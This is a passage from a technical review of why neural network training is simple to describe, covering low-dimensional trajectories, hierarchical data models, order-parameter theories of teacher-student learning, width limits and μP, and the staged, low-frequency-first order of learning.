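Sloppy inputs reduce the scatter between runs, but they also bend the path of each run, which works against low dimension. If all the eigenvalues were equal, every component of the residual would shrink at the same rate, and the predictions would move in a straight line to the target. When the eigenvalues are unequal, the predictions first move along the leading pattern and only later turn towards the others.

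### From linear models to deep networks

In an appendix, *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* uses artificial data to separate the effect of the inputs from that of the rest of the task. Each input consisted of 200 random numbers, and a small fixed network assigned it to one of five classes. In one version of the data, all 200 directions had nearly equal variance. In the other, the variance fell by about 40% from each direction to the next. Across 160 configurations of fully connected networks, ten dimensions accounted for about 99% of the explained stress, and the figure was slightly lower for the inputs with unequal variance.

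Sloppy inputs aren't necessary for low-dimensional training. In the linear model, runs that start close together and share a target follow similar paths whatever the input spectrum, which suggests why. The spectrum mattered more when the initial weights made untrained networks confident in arbitrary answers. With sloppy inputs, paths from different starting points quickly merged, and the top three dimensions captured more of the stress than they did with equal variances. How much the input statistics contribute therefore depends on how different the starting points are.

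The best evidence for real photographs is a direct comparison between linear and deep models. Mao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, using either the raw pixels or the output of a scattering transform, which is a fixed set of unlearned filters. They computed InPCA axes from the linear models alone, then placed the deep networks on them. These axes preserved distances among all the models, linear and deep, almost as well as axes computed from every model. The score was clearly lower for the deep networks alone, which is the stricter test because the combined score also counts how well the axes fit the linear models they were computed from. All the deep networks also fit the training data perfectly, which none of the linear models did.

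Two further measurements by the CIFAR-10 team suggest that the simplicity comes more from the task than from the training method. The shortest path from the uniform guess to the correct labels lies largely within the same few dimensions, although the networks take a different route. Axes computed from the predictions on only 50 of the 50,000 training images also preserve the distances between networks well, so progress on different images must be highly redundant.

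The derivation extends to kernel methods if the dot product in $K$ is replaced with another measure of similarity. The eigenvalues of the new $K$ can fall quickly even if those of the inputs do not. The derivation also describes a network in lazy training, where the kernel hardly changes. In rich training the kernel changes along with the features, so the formula no longer applies as it stands. The linear theory shows that a task can confine a flexible model to a few dimensions, but it has not yet been extended to networks that learn their own features.

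### Structure that a spectrum misses

A correlation matrix records only how pairs of inputs vary together. Random images with the same correlations as photographs of dogs look something like clouds. Pairwise correlations largely miss structure such as hierarchy, in which edges make up an eye, eyes and a nose make up a face, and a face is part of a dog. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about a theory of deep learning, acknowledge that data distributions "have defied simple characterization".

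*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* turns this idea into an artificial task, the random hierarchy model, which generates each input from its label. A label produces a group of $s$ high-level features, each of those produces a group of $s$ lower-level features, and so on through $L$ levels. Each label or feature has $m$ possible groups, all equally likely. These groups are synonyms, because swapping one for another never changes the label. The rules are drawn at random once, at the start, and no group can come from two different features.

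One of the paper's settings has three levels, 8 classes, 8 possible features at each level and 8 synonyms for each feature, and every feature produces a pair. An input is a string of eight symbols, and all $8^8$ possible strings, nearly 17 million, occur equally often. The symbols are therefore independent, and the inputs don't lie on a lower-dimensional surface. The label depends on all eight symbols, so changing just one can change it.

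Deep networks can still learn this task from few examples. With $n_c$ classes, the number they need is approximately

$$P^* \simeq n_c\,m^L,$$

which is 4,096 here, or one string in 4,096. Networks with only one hidden layer, which Cagnetta and colleagues tested on shorter strings, needed a number proportional to the total number of strings. Adding a fourth level to the example doubles the length and multiplies the number of possible strings by 17 million, but a deep network should need only eight times as many examples.

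The advantage comes from coarse-graining. Replacing each pair of symbols with the feature that produced it halves the string's length and removes the choice of synonym. Repeating this shrinks the description in the example from 24 bits to 12, then 6, then the 3 bits that identify the label. To do this, the network has to learn which pairs are synonyms. It can infer this from how often each pair occurs with each label, because these frequencies are the same for synonyms.

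The formula for $P^*$ follows from asking when those frequencies become visible. Suppose there are $v$ possible features at each level. A class leads to any given position in the input by $m^L$ sequences of choices, and these are spread over $mv$ distinct groups of symbols. Each group gets $m^L/(mv)$ of them on average, with random fluctuations whose relative size is one over the square root of that number. The fluctuations are the signal, since without them every group would be equally common in every class. In a training set of $P$ examples, about $P/(n_c m v)$ belong to a given class and show a given group, so the sampling noise has a relative size of one over the square root of *that* number. Setting noise equal to signal gives

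$$\frac{P}{n_c m v}=\frac{m^L}{mv}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P=n_c m^L.$$

In the example, both numbers under the square root equal 8 when $P=4{,}096$, so signal and noise are each about 35%.

The experiments support this mechanism. Cagnetta and colleagues measured how much a layer's representation changes when synonyms are swapped, relative to how much it differs between two random inputs. This sensitivity and the test error both dropped at about $P^*$ examples, and the dimension of the representations fell too. When they constructed rules that removed the correlations between groups and labels, deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) likewise describes learning without these correlations as essentially impossible. Lazy networks needed exponentially many examples,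 even when their architecture matched the hierarchy. So the low dimension here is a property of the representations and appears only when training changes the features.

It is harder to say how closely real data resemble this model. For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, and predict that a network needs between about 1,000 and 30,000 training images. Modern networks need a comparable number, but the team did not measure the number of levels or synonyms, and a fourth level would raise the upper estimate to about 500,000. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) attributes the model's tractability to its regular structure and lack of ambiguity. Language is less regular, and many of its words, such as "bank", are ambiguous.

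### Why natural data might be cheap to model

Physics gives a reason to expect helpful structure in at least some data. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2017) considers greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels. An arbitrary rule for the probability that an image shows a cat would require a list of $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ numbers. Networks work with far fewer parameters, so the rules people care about must be very unusual.

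Lin and colleagues describe what makes real-world data unusual using the surprisal $-\ln p(x\mid y)$, which is large when data $x$ are unlikely given a cause $y$. In physics, the surprisal is often a polynomial of low order, typically 2 to 4, so each term involves only a few variables. Locality removes most of the terms, since things directly affect only their surroundings, and symmetry makes many of the remaining coefficients equal. For example, a general quadratic surprisal for a sound recording of 1,000 air pressures has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighbouring moments interact, it needs a few thousand, and if the rules are also the same at every moment, it needs three.

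Networks can compute such polynomials cheaply because four neurons are enough to multiply two numbers. Take a smooth neuron response $\sigma$ whose second derivative at zero, $\sigma_2$, is not zero. Two neurons that receive $z$ and $-z$ have a combined output $s(z)=\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)$, which for small $z$ is close to a constant plus $\sigma_2 z^2$. One such pair for $u+v$ and another for $u-v$ then give the product of two small numbers:

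$$uv \approx \frac{s(u+v)-s(u-v)}{4\sigma_2}.$$

Depth greatly reduces the number of neurons needed to multiply many numbers. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with a single hidden layer needs at least $2^n$ neurons to multiply $n$ numbers, which is 1,024 for ten numbers. A deep network can multiply the ten numbers two at a time with about 40 neurons.

They then argue that nature often produces data in stages, much as the random hierarchy model does. In their example, around ten cosmological parameters determine the statistics of the early universe, and further steps produce the $10^{12}$ numbers recorded by the Planck satellite. They prove that an ideal observer can reverse such a process one stage at a time, keeping all the information the data still contain about the earlier stages. The quantities kept at each stage are perfect macro-variables in the sense of the first section.

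This argument is about how many neurons and parameters a network needs. Lin and colleagues leave aside whether training can find good parameter values. The random hierarchy task without correlations, for example, is still a chain of simple local rules, so a modest deep network could represent it, but the trained networks failed to learn it. Simple laws can also produce complicated data if some of the variables are hidden or the instruments scramble them, so Lin and colleagues say that locality has to be checked case by case.

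For text, the argument is much weaker. Lin and colleagues expect drawings, text and music to be more complex than simple physical systems, but to resemble the natural data that inspired them much more than random functions. That is probably true, but it would also be true of almost any structured data. This resemblance doesn't show that a low-order polynomial can describe sentences, or explain why locality should hold when a verb can depend on a subject many words earlier. A short generating procedure isn't enough to make data simple either, because encryption is a short procedure whose output is meant to look random.

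In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) tested whether hierarchy helps with text. They built "tree-grams", which learn hidden features from data and predict the next token by merging the vectors of neighbouring tokens level by level. They trained these models mainly on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic stories. For contexts of up to about seven tokens, tree-grams predicted as well as large language models, and other simple models did much worse. The large language models agreed with one another, which suggests that they are close to the best possible score. With longer contexts, up to 31 tokens, tree-grams fell behind deep transformers of the same size.

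Local merging seems to capture most of what is predictable over short stretches of simple text. When Das and colleagues let the model use many arrangements of merges, it relied mainly on a few, and they could remove up to 95% of the arrangements with little effect. The deficit at longer range could mean that text has dependencies that don't fit a tree of local merges. But Das and colleagues point out that it could also come from the training procedure, which they have not yet optimised for tree-grams.

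## Why can averages describe a network with billions of parameters?

Some large systems become predictable without any structure, so structure in the data can't be the only source of simplicity. The molecules in a litre of air move almost independently, and the pressure stays steady because so many of them contribute to it. Many important quantities in a network are also sums over a huge number of weights or neurons, and they can be predictable for the same reason.

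### Concentration

The sum of $N$ independent random numbers, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, is $N$ on average. It typically differs from $N$ by about $\sqrt N$, so the relative error is about $1/\sqrt N$, which is 10% for a hundred numbers and 0.1% for a million. This effect, known as concentration, makes the sum predictable even though each number is random.

Averaging still reduces random variation when the numbers depend weakly on each other, but a tendency they all share can limit the reduction. If each number has variance 1 and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is $\rho + (1-\rho)/N$. With $\rho = 0.01$, the typical error never falls below 0.1, however many numbers there are. Neurons in a network learn from the same data, so they could easily become correlated. Anyone using a theory based on averages has to show that these correlations are small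 enough to ignore, or include variables that account for them.

### One neuron learning from another

The perceptron is a single neuron that answers yes or no according to the sign of $w\cdot x$. Suppose a "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights $w^*$ labels random inputs, and a "student" with weights $w$ tries to copy it. The cosine of the angle between their weight vectors is the overlap

$$R=\frac{w\cdot w^*}{|w|\,|w^*|}.$$

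Physicists call a macro-variable like this an order parameter when its value fixes the behaviour of a large system. If the inputs are isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction, the student's error rate is

$$\frac{\arccos R}{\pi}.$$

Only the part of $x$ in the plane containing $w$ and $w^*$ affects either perceptron's answer. Each perceptron cuts this plane in half along a line perpendicular to its weights, and the two lines cross at the angle $\theta=\arccos R$. The perceptrons disagree inside two wedges of angle $\theta$, which together make up a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of the directions in the plane.

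With $R=0.9$ the error rate is 14.4%, whether the student has ten weights or ten billion. The overlap determines only the error rate, not which inputs the student gets wrong. Two students with $R=0.9$ that are otherwise unrelated have an overlap of 0.81 with each other, so they disagree on 20% of inputs.

The error formula holds for any number of weights, and concentration comes in when predicting $R$ itself. Suppose the student adds up all the inputs that the teacher labels yes and subtracts those it labels no, and the input coordinates are independent Gaussians with unit variance. Each example then adds about 0.8 (exactly $\sqrt{2/\pi}$) on average along the teacher's direction. In every other direction the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. After $P$ examples, the student's weight vector has a length of about $0.8P$ along the teacher's direction and $\sqrt{PN}$ across it,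 so

$$R\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi N/(2P)}}.$$

Reaching $R=0.9$ takes about 6.7 examples per weight. With a thousand weights, $R$ is typically within about 0.004 of this prediction, and with a million, within about 0.0001. At both sizes, though, the random part of a typical weight is about half as large as the part that comes from the teacher.

A single overlap is enough only because the inputs vary equally in all directions. If they vary far more in some directions, a mismatch there causes more errors, so the order parameter has to weight those directions more heavily.

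### Equations for a two-layer network

In 1995, Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, extended this approach to networks with a hidden layer, a layer of neurons between input and output. Their student adds up the responses of $K$ hidden neurons with weight vectors $w_i$, and the teacher has $M$ hidden neurons with weight vectors $w^*_n$. Training is online, so every step uses a fresh example. The order parameters are the overlaps

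$$Q_{ik}=w_i\cdot w_k,\qquad R_{in}=w_i\cdot w^*_n,\qquad T_{nm}=w^*_n\cdot w^*_m.$$

These overlaps are enough because the input affects the two outputs only through the weighted sums $w_i\cdot x$ and $w^*_n\cdot x$. With many independent input coordinates, the sums are jointly Gaussian, and $Q$, $R$ and $T$ are their covariances. The average error therefore depends only on the overlaps. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022) likewise reduces the problem of tracking the error to tracking the joint distribution of these sums.

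The current overlaps also determine how the overlaps change on average. A training step adds a small multiple of $x$ to $w_i$, so it changes $R_{in}$ by the same multiple of $w^*_n\cdot x$. The size of that multiple depends on the same weighted sums, so the average change is a function of $Q$, $R$ and $T$. Each step changes the overlaps by an amount of order $1/N$, so a visible change takes about $N$ steps, over which the randomness averages out. With three hidden neurons in each network, 15 changing numbers describe training, however many inputs there are.

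In this three-neuron example, every student neuron soon resembles all the teacher neurons equally, and the error plateaus at about 0.02. This state is unstable. Tiny differences between the initial overlaps grow until each student neuron specialises in one teacher neuron, and then the error falls to zero. (The next section discusses why shared structure comes first.) Saad and Solla started with overlaps of at most $10^{-12}$. The length of the plateau depends on the size of the initial differences, so a few macro-variables can describe training, but its timing is still sensitive to small chance differences in the initial weights.

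In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks in the teacher-student setup*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved that the expected error between the overlaps and the solution of these equations is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt N$, where the constant depends on how long training lasts. The proof assumes independent Gaussian inputs, a fixed number of hidden neurons and a smooth, bounded neuron response. A single training run with 784 inputs already matched the equations well.

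The equations also predict the final error of a student with more neurons than its teacher. When the labels are slightly noisy, the learning rate is small and only the first layer is trained, the error is proportional to $L+M/\sqrt3$, where $M$ is the number of teacher neurons and $L$ is the number of extra neurons in the student. For a teacher with four neurons, four extra student neurons nearly triple the error. When Goldt and colleagues trained both layers, the error stayed constant or fell as the student grew.

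### When summary statistics close

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, gave general conditions under which a short list of statistics $u$ obeys its own equations. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent with examples chosen at random.) The main condition is that, as the dimension grows, the expected change per step depends on the weights $w$ only through $u$:

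$$\frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(w_{t+1})-u(w_t)\,\big|\,w_t\big]\;\to\;h(u(w_t)),$$

where $\delta$ is the step size. If two sets of weights share the same $u$ but would change it differently, the list is missing something. The size of the random fluctuations must also depend only on $u$. Under these conditions and some limits on how irregular the loss can be, they proved that the statistics converge to the solution of

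$$du = h(u)\,dt+\sqrt{\Sigma(u)}\,dB.$$

Here $dB$ is random noise and $\Sigma$ sets its strength. When $\Sigma$ is zero, the starting values of the statistics determine the path they follow.

Step size affects the equations themselves. If $g$ is the gradient on one example, a step changes the squared length of the weights to

$$|w-\delta g|^2=|w|^2-2\delta\,w\cdot g+\delta^2|g|^2.$$

The last term can matter even when $\delta$ is small, because $|g|^2$ is a sum over all the weights and is typically proportional to their number $N$. If $\delta$ is about $1/N$, the last two terms are of similar size. If $\delta$ is much smaller, the last term becomes negligible and the statistics follow ordinary gradient descent on the average loss. Ben Arous and colleagues showed that only one scaling of the step size can produce the extra term, and that this term can change where training ends up.

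A short list of variables can still allow several outcomes. A closed list of 22 statistics describes a network learning a high-dimensional version of the XOR problem, a standard task that a network without a hidden layer can't solve. Starting from random weights, a small network had a 29 in 32 chance of converging to a poor classifier. The chance of reaching the best possible classifier approached 1 as the hidden layer grew.

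These analyses all start with a known target function and a mathematical model of the data, which suggest what to measure. For less structured problems, Ben Arous and colleagues propose starting with a quantity of interest, such as the loss, and adding statistics until the list closes, much like Shalizi and Moore's observer. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that a short closed list exists. A language model has no known teacher weights for computing overlaps, and its training text isn't Gaussian, so the theorem doesn't identify which variables, if any, would form such a list for it.

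### Infinitely wide networks

The number of overlaps grows with the square of the number of hidden neurons, so this method becomes unwieldy for wide networks. Another approach is to let the width go to infinity and average over neurons. Consider a network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x),$$

where $\phi$ is the neurons' response and all the weights $a_j$ and $w_j$ start out random and independent. For any input, the output is a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it has a Gaussian distribution across random starts. The outputs on several inputs are jointly Gaussian, so their covariances describe them completely. In a deeper network, the same argument applies one layer at a time.

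The tangent kernel, which is the kernel $K$ from the first section, also becomes predictable. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $a_j$ is $\phi(w_j\cdot x)/\sqrt n$, so these weights contribute

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \phi(w_j\cdot x)\,\phi(w_j\cdot x')$$

to the kernel. This is an average over neurons, and it concentrates. The weights $w_j$ contribute a similar average.

The kernel then barely changes during training, because training can finish before any single neuron has changed much. If every weight moves by about $1/\sqrt n$ in a direction that reduces the error, each one changes the output by about $1/n$, and together they change it by an amount of order one. With 10,000 neurons, each weight needs to move by only about 1% of its typical initial size. The previous section's formula for the residuals therefore applies in this lazy limit.

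Dividing the output by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$ gives the rich limit. Each weight then has so little influence that all of them must move by an amount of order one to change the output appreciably. The learning rate has to grow with $n$ for the weights to move this far. As they move, the hidden neurons' responses change, and so does the kernel.

| | Lazy limit | Rich limit |
|---|---|---|
| Output divided by | $\sqrt n$ | $n$ |
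| Output before training | order 1 | order $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Movement of each weight | order $1/\sqrt n$ | order 1 |
| Kernel during training | fixed | changes |

Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a student network of 200 hidden neurons learning from a teacher network with three. When they multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weight vectors grew and clustered around the teacher's directions. Multiplying the output by 30 produced the lazy training described in the first section. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning of language models is close to lazy, although lazy theories often overestimate how much data ordinary training needs.

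In the rich limit, a network can be described by the distribution of its neurons over all possible weight vectors, without following each neuron. This description is still large. The distribution changes during training, and for a network with a million inputs it is over a space of at least a million dimensions. A few numbers can summarise it only if there is further structure.

Depth brings a similar choice of scaling. In networks where each layer adds to a running total, theorists can scale each layer's contribution as $1/\text{depth}$ or $1/\sqrt{\text{depth}}$. Both scalings give stable limits, but transformers converge to qualitatively different solutions in the two limits. Simon and colleagues consider it unclear which limit matters more.

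### Transferring training settings

If wide networks approach a common limit, engineers should be able to learn something about a large network by studying a small one. They use this idea to choose learning rates, because repeatedly training the largest models to tune them is too expensive.

The best learning rate normally depends on width. Adam, the optimiser from the TinyLoRA example, moves every weight by about the learning rate $\eta$ at each step. When a hidden neuron receives $n$ signals, the changes to its incoming weights can add up and shift its total input by about $\eta n$. A network twice as wide then needs roughly half the learning rate. Setting $\eta=\eta_0/n$ for such layers removes this dependence, so researchers can tune $\eta_0$ on a narrow network. The Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP, applies similar rules to every layer so that features keep changing during training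 at any width.

In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, researchers trained transformers of various widths on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as width grew under the standard settings, but stayed nearly constant under μP. This supports the claim that one macroscopic property of training stabilizes at finite widths. It doesn't show that wide and narrow networks learn the same features or make the same mistakes.

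The theory also leaves part of the success unexplained. It describes the limit of infinite width, but real widths are far smaller than the number of training examples, and transfer is useful only if the best settings stabilise quickly as width grows. Simon and colleagues point to evidence that, under μP, a small set of spectral statistics stabilises quickly and approximately determines the best settings. These statistics would be the sort of macro-variables that such a theory needs.

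### Finite networks that learn features

Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning in Some CNNs* (convolutional networks), looked for averages that remain useful at finite width. They studied gradient descent with added noise and a penalty on large weights, run until the statistics of the weights stopped changing. They argue that the layers then influence each other only through two kernels per layer. One averages products of the neurons' inputs for each pair of training examples, and the other does the same for their outputs. The individual neurons still fluctuate almost like independent Gaussians, but with covariances adapted to the task.

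Two effects of finite width have different sizes. Ordinary fluctuations shrink as the width $N$ grows. The strength of feature learning depends on

$$\chi\;\propto\;\frac{n^2}{N}\times(\text{mean squared training error}),$$

where $n$ is now the number of training examples. The factor $n^2$ comes from a sum over pairs of examples, all of which can pull the kernel the same way. A network may therefore be wide enough for averages to work well and still be far from the lazy limit.

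The team tested the resulting equations on a two-layer convolutional network with 1,600 training examples. The predictions were accurate at 320 and 640 channels. Each channel is a filter that the network slides across the input. The first-order correction to the infinite-width theory would have required many more than 633 channels to be accurate (see the section on renormalisation). In a three-layer convolutional network, the first-layer weights varied about six times as much along the teacher's direction as along random directions, but their distribution was still almost perfectly Gaussian.

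There is less evidence from real photographs. Seroussi and colleagues trained a deeper network on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images and found very weak correlations between channels and between layers, as the theory assumes. Most of the distributions were close to Gaussian, with exceptions along the leading directions of the first two layers. Their derivation is a physicist's argument, not a rigorous proof. It also doesn't cover feature learning in fully connected networks with the usual output scaling, where such learning becomes appreciable only at very small widths.

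A description with two kernels per layer can still be large. For 1,024 training examples, each kernel contains 524,800 distinct numbers. Averaging removes the individual neurons from the description, but further compression depends on the kernels' spectra.

### Letting data and models grow together

If the width goes to infinity while the training set stays fixed, the network can fit its training data perfectly, so this limit can't explain how performance changes when model and data grow together. Simon and colleagues therefore expect a theory of scaling laws to need joint limits, which keep a ratio such as examples to parameters fixed.

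The order of limits can matter even for plain random data. Suppose $N$ independent coordinates all have variance 1, and we estimate their covariance matrix from $P$ examples. If $N$ is fixed and $P$ grows, every eigenvalue of the estimate approaches the true value of 1. If both grow with $P=4N$, the eigenvalues spread out between 0.25 and 2.25. Each entry still becomes more accurate, but the number of entries grows too, and their small errors add up. The shape of the spectrum is still predictable, so concentration still occurs, but for different quantities.

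*Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) studies the teacher-student problem in a joint limit, where the teacher and student each have $k$ hidden neurons and $k$ grows in proportion to the number of inputs $d$. With $k=400$ there are already 160,000 teacher-student overlaps, so the analysis uses their distribution instead of following each one.

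Early in training, this distribution is close to Gaussian, and two order parameters are enough. One measures agreement between the sums of the two networks' weight vectors, and the other between their matrices $W^\top W$, where the rows of $W$ are a network's weight vectors. They track how well the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function. The resulting equations closely matched the loss in simulations up to a plateau. At the plateau, the student's $W^\top W$ agrees with the teacher's, but the student's neurons can still be arbitrary rotated mixtures of the teacher's neurons, so the student has learned a good approximation without finding any individual teacher neuron.

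If the neurons' response has only linear and quadratic parts, the two order parameters describe training all the way to zero loss. Otherwise, the student neurons eventually specialise, some overlaps become large, and the Gaussian description fails. Zhou and colleagues found no small closed set of equations for this stage, though they could estimate when it begins. At a fixed learning rate, the number of examples needed grows approximately as

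$$k^{\,1+r/2},$$

up to a logarithmic factor, where $r\ge3$ is the degree of the first part of the response beyond the quadratic. Simulations with up to 560 neurons agreed with this estimate for $r$ from 3 to 6.

The network has $kd$ weights, a number that grows as $k^2$. Learning the quadratic part takes a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of weights. Specialisation takes at least about $k^{2.5}$ examples, so the number it requires per weight rises as the network grows. In this model, a large network trained on a fixed number of examples per weight would stay in the stage that two averages describe, and its neurons would never match individual features of the teacher.

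## Why does training pick up coarse features first?

In Saad and Solla's three-neuron example, the student learned what the teacher's neurons had in common long before it learned how they differed. This happens because the student's initial weights are small. A neuron that receives a small total input responds almost linearly, so the student starts out as a nearly linear model and can learn only the linear part of the teacher's function. That part depends on the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, and the weight vectors of all the student neurons turn towards that sum. Many networks learn in stages like this, and the simplest of them has an exact solution.

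### A network that learns in stages

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, removed the nonlinear response from a two-layer network, leaving $y=W_2W_1x$. A single matrix could compute the same functions, but the network learns differently because its two layers are multiplied together.

The network learns the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each linking a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs with some strength $s$. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the example of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The strongest mode, with strength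 2.6, captures what all four share. The distinction between animals and plants has strength 1.7, and those between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have strength 1. Broad distinctions are stronger because more items contribute to them.

If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the initial weights don't mix the modes, each mode evolves independently. Let $a$ be its weight in the first layer and $b$ its weight in the second, so its current strength is $u=ab$. Gradient descent on $\frac12(s-ab)^2$ gives

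$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a(s-ab),$$

where the learning rate sets the unit of time $\tau$. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, they stay equal, and

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u),\qquad u(t)=\frac{s}{1+(s/u_0-1)\,e^{-2st/\tau}}.$$

Growth is slow at first because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight, which is small. It then accelerates, and slows again as $u$ approaches $s$. Starting from $u_0=0.001$, a mode with $s=3$ reaches 98% of its final strength by time $2\tau$, while a mode with $s=1$ reaches about 5%. In a one-layer network starting from zero, both would have reached 86%. The input variances are equal here, so the staging comes from multiplying two layers, whereas in the linear regression discussed earlier it came from unequal variances.

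Smaller initial weights sharpen the stages. While $u$ is small it grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to $s$, and it takes about $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln(s/u_0)$ to reach half its final strength. Reducing $u_0$ lengthens this wait, especially for weak modes, but the rise itself takes as long as before. The stages therefore move further apart:

| Initial strength $u_0$ | Progress of the $s=1$ mode when the $s=3$ mode reaches 98% |
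|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% |
| 0.001 | 5% |
| 0.000001 | 0.05% |

If training stops when only $k$ modes have risen, the network computes something close to the best rank-$k$ approximation of the full solution. In the example of the four living things, if every mode starts at one millionth, the two broadest modes have reached at least 95% of their strength at time $5\tau$, and the other two only 2%. The network then gives nearly the same output for the canary and the salmon, with "moves" near full strength and "flies" and "swims" each near half. Its hidden representations also vary mainly along two directions, because each mode contributes in proportion to $\sqrt u$. A few variables can therefore describe the function and the representations, even though every individual weight may still be changing.

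In simulations with 32 items and 1,000 properties, linear networks that started from small random weights followed these curves closely. A network with a nonlinear response behaved similarly, though Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the task. Simon and colleagues list other factors that make the stages of learning more distinct, including greater depth, noisier gradients from small batches and a penalty on large weights.

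There are fewer proofs for nonlinear networks. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have established the full sequence of plateaus and sudden drops in some linear networks, and in two-layer nonlinear networks for particular training data, but the problem remains open for deeper nonlinear networks. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) shows, without assumptions about the structure of the data, that a simpler function approximates the training dynamics while the weights are small, whatever the number of neurons. This proves a bias towards simplicity but doesn't identify the features the network learns.

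### Low frequencies and simple statistics

For nonlinear networks, researchers need another definition of coarse, such as low frequency, which means that a function changes slowly as its input changes. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network with 256 neurons per layer on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50, sampled at 200 points. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest.

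In the two-layer linear network, the stronger part of the target is learned first. Here the weaker part was learned first, which fits the kernel formula from the linear regression better. In that formula, the learning speed depends on a pattern's eigenvalue, not on how much of the pattern the target contains. For very wide, shallow networks, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a learning time that grows as the square of the frequency, so frequency 50 would take a hundred times as long as frequency 5. Rahaman and colleagues suggest another reason: large high-frequency components require large weights, and gradient descent increases the weights only gradually.

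They also added waves of noise to the labels of handwritten digits. Even strong high-frequency noise hardly affected the network's best score on held-out images, because the network fitted the true labels before it began to fit the noise. Low-frequency noise lowered the score. Stopping training early therefore filters out noise only if the noise is harder to learn than the signal.

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, confirmed the bias toward low frequencies in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But changes that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies only near examples of each class, so lower frequency isn't always better.

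Coarse can also be defined in terms of the data. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) asked which statistics of the images a network uses at each point in training. They built three imitations of CIFAR-10. For the crudest, they drew each class from a Gaussian distribution with the same average image and pixel covariances as the real class, and no other structure. They used image-generating networks to produce the other two, which were increasingly realistic. They then trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, on each version from the same initial weights and tested it on real photographs. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the Gaussian imitation was as accurate as one trained on real photographs. The match lasted about 1,000 steps with the intermediate imitation and about 2,000 with the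 most realistic one.

With 128 images per step, 50 steps cover only about an eighth of the data, so the Gaussian description fails very early. The same ordering appeared in other architectures and in a network already trained on ImageNet, so small random initial weights can't be the whole cause.

A model can learn to use more complex statistics without computing a more complex function. Refinetti and colleagues also analysed a perceptron, whose boundary between two classes is always flat. During training, it first used only the difference between the class averages, then the covariances, and finally higher-order statistics. The boundary rotated at each stage but became no more complex. By contrast, *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that deep networks start with an essentially linear classifier and move on to more complex ones, but it leaves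 the reason as an open question.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design by training on real data and testing on artificial data. They edited photographs of one class so that their averages and covariances matched those of another, changing the pixels as little as possible. A network that relies on these statistics should assign the edited images to the new class. After 1,024 training steps, one convolutional network did so more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This rate fell later in training, often to below 10%. Model size made very little difference.

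Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, showed a similar order. The test texts matched the training data in the frequencies of either single tokens or pairs of neighbouring tokens. Performance peaked first on the single-token text. On both kinds of text, it then got worse until roughly step 1,000 and later improved again. The later improvement seems to reflect the models' ability to infer a text's statistics while reading it, though the evidence is correlational.

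Belrose and colleagues suggest that networks might learn simple statistics first because high-order statistics contribute only tiny terms to the average loss at the start of training. These terms come from expanding the average loss around the average input. Each is a statistic of order $n$ times an $n$-th derivative of the loss, divided by a factor that typically grows like $n!$. The argument is heuristic, since it assumes that the derivatives behave well and explains little about what happens once training has changed them.

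Some tasks have no simple statistics for a network to learn first. For example, when bits are random, the parity of $k$ of them (whether an odd number are 1) is independent of any smaller group of those bits. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), the number of training steps a network needs to find the relevant $k$ bits among $n$ grows as a power of $n$, with an exponent that rises with $k$. The loss stays flat for most of that time and then drops sharply, although the signal inside the network grows gradually throughout.

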